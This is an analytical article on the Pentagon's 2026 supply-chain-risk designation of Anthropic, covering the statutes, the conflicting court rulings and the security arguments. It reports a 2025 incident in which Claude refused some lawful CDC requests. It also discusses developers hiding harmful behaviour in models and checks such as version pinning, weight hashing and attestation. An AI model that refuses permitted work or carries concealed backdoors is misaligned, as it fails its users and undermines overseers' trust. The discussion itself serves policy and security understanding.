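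On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

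Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this ban.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the department's justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, the next working day. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and an occasion when the company's leadership had questioned a military use of Claude. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Hegseth made the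 formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two laws

Hegseth made one designation under each of these laws:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate certain technology products |
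| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Normally 30 days to respond before the decision; in urgent cases the agency can act first |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with the less intrusive measures considered and why they would not do | Yes |
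| Evidence the government may withhold | The Secretary can limit disclosure of the reasons | The agency can hold back sensitive details, and the court can read classified evidence in private |

A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic (2026) told the court it received the notice on 4 March but did not see the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Secrecy does not seem to explain the delay, because the government publicly filed its whole record in the California case.

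Both designations barred Anthropic from acting as a subcontractor on the work they covered. The 2010 law covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that under that law contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But in a much broader memo of 5 March, the department told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to all defence contracts.

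The notice under the 2018 law, quoted in the petition by Anthropic (2026), covered every Anthropic product within the law's scope. It took effect immediately and would last until the Secretary ended it in writing.

### Opposite rulings

On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled against the designation under the 2010 law and against the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

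Both courts held that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the government's action was serious enough to count as retaliation if those arguments had caused it. They disagreed about whether the arguments had caused it. Katsas relied on the order of events, as extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show. The department had worked with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term.

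Lin concluded from what officials had written that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in his announcement.

The order of events is good evidence that the refusal triggered the decision, but it does not explain why the memo counted press statements as part of the risk. The case before Lin was also broader. It covered a ban across the whole government and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors' private business, which look more like punishment than removing one product from the Pentagon's supply chain does.

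The courts also disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, so a company that openly insisted on contract terms did not qualify. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude as a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

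The 2018 law's wording probably made the government's task easier, since "any person" is broader than "adversary". Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Henderson concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

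Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusation before the designation took effect, and Lin held that this violated its right to due process.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s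 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect. In the Law360 article *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

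### Why the military wants no restrictions

A commander who relies on an AI system in combat has to know that it will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, officers under attack could lose minutes waiting for the company to answer. The department and Anthropic could also disagree about whether a particular weapon was autonomous or a particular search was mass surveillance, and might discover the disagreement only during an operation.

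Another argument is democratic, since elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the military fights. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

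The department said ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department and refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

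These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. But they concern restrictions that Anthropic had stated openly and the department could reject. To treat them as a supply-chain risk, the government also had to argue that a company willing to object in public might interfere in secret.

That step has some basis. Anthropic had said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and it controls how Claude is trained. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

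An incident in 2025 partly supports this worry. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident shows that a developer's training choices can interfere with lawful government work, which is a reason to test a model carefully. But it is weak evidence that the developer would be willing to commit sabotage.

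### Would the argument cover every AI supplier?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it, filter its answers or switch it off at any time. If that power alone makes a supplier a security risk, then every developer that hosts its own model is a security risk.

Claude Gov gave Anthropic much less control. Evidence that the government did not dispute showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model after delivering it to the department or a contractor. Michael nevertheless said in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers eventually said that live access was not the department's "true concern".

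They focused instead on the possibility that Anthropic would hide something harmful in a new version. Any developer that supplies new versions could do this, including one that had agreed to "all lawful uses", and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department excluded Anthropic and kept other AI suppliers because it judged that Anthropic in particular might misuse its influence over its model.

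Officials are entitled to make such judgements before any harm occurs, and courts usually defer to them on national security. But this judgement fits poorly with what the department did. Days before the designation, Hegseth was considering forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after, Michael was trying to agree a contract with the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun to use it.

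The department may have kept negotiating because a signed contract might have reduced Anthropic's motive to interfere. But the department's lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause.

### Checks short of exclusion

A buyer can guard against unwanted changes by pinning a version, which means running one approved model until the buyer chooses to replace it. The department already had most of this protection. Claude Gov did not change after delivery, and an update meant installing a whole new model. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model on realistic tasks, and the department decided when to deploy it. The department could also have recorded a hash of the approved weights and used remote attestation to confirm that each server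 was running them.

Neither measure would reveal harmful behaviour that the developer had trained into the model before delivery. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such behaviour. It was fair to decide the case on that basis, but back-door detection has a poor record on large models, and that record supports the department's worry better than its lawyers' arguments did.

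Outside inspectors could have checked more if Anthropic had given them its training data, code and records, much as Huawei gave British inspectors its source code. They might have found signs of deliberate tampering, but they could not have ruled it out. The department would have as much reason to inspect whichever company replaced Anthropic.

Pinning also becomes less attractive as better models appear, because a military that keeps an old version falls behind. But it has to decide again whether to trust each new version it accepts. Keeping a second supplier's model ready would help if the first supplier withdrew, or if its model refused an order or failed a test.

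Both laws required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth stated that none was, but Lin found no discussion of any alternative in Michael's memo, in the rest of the record or in six identical letters to congressional committees. Her order mentions no proposal from either side for attestation or an outside inspection. Anthropic had offered to change the contract and to help the department move to another supplier, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If the department had told it earlier, Anthropic could at least have explained that it had no way to switch off a deployed model.
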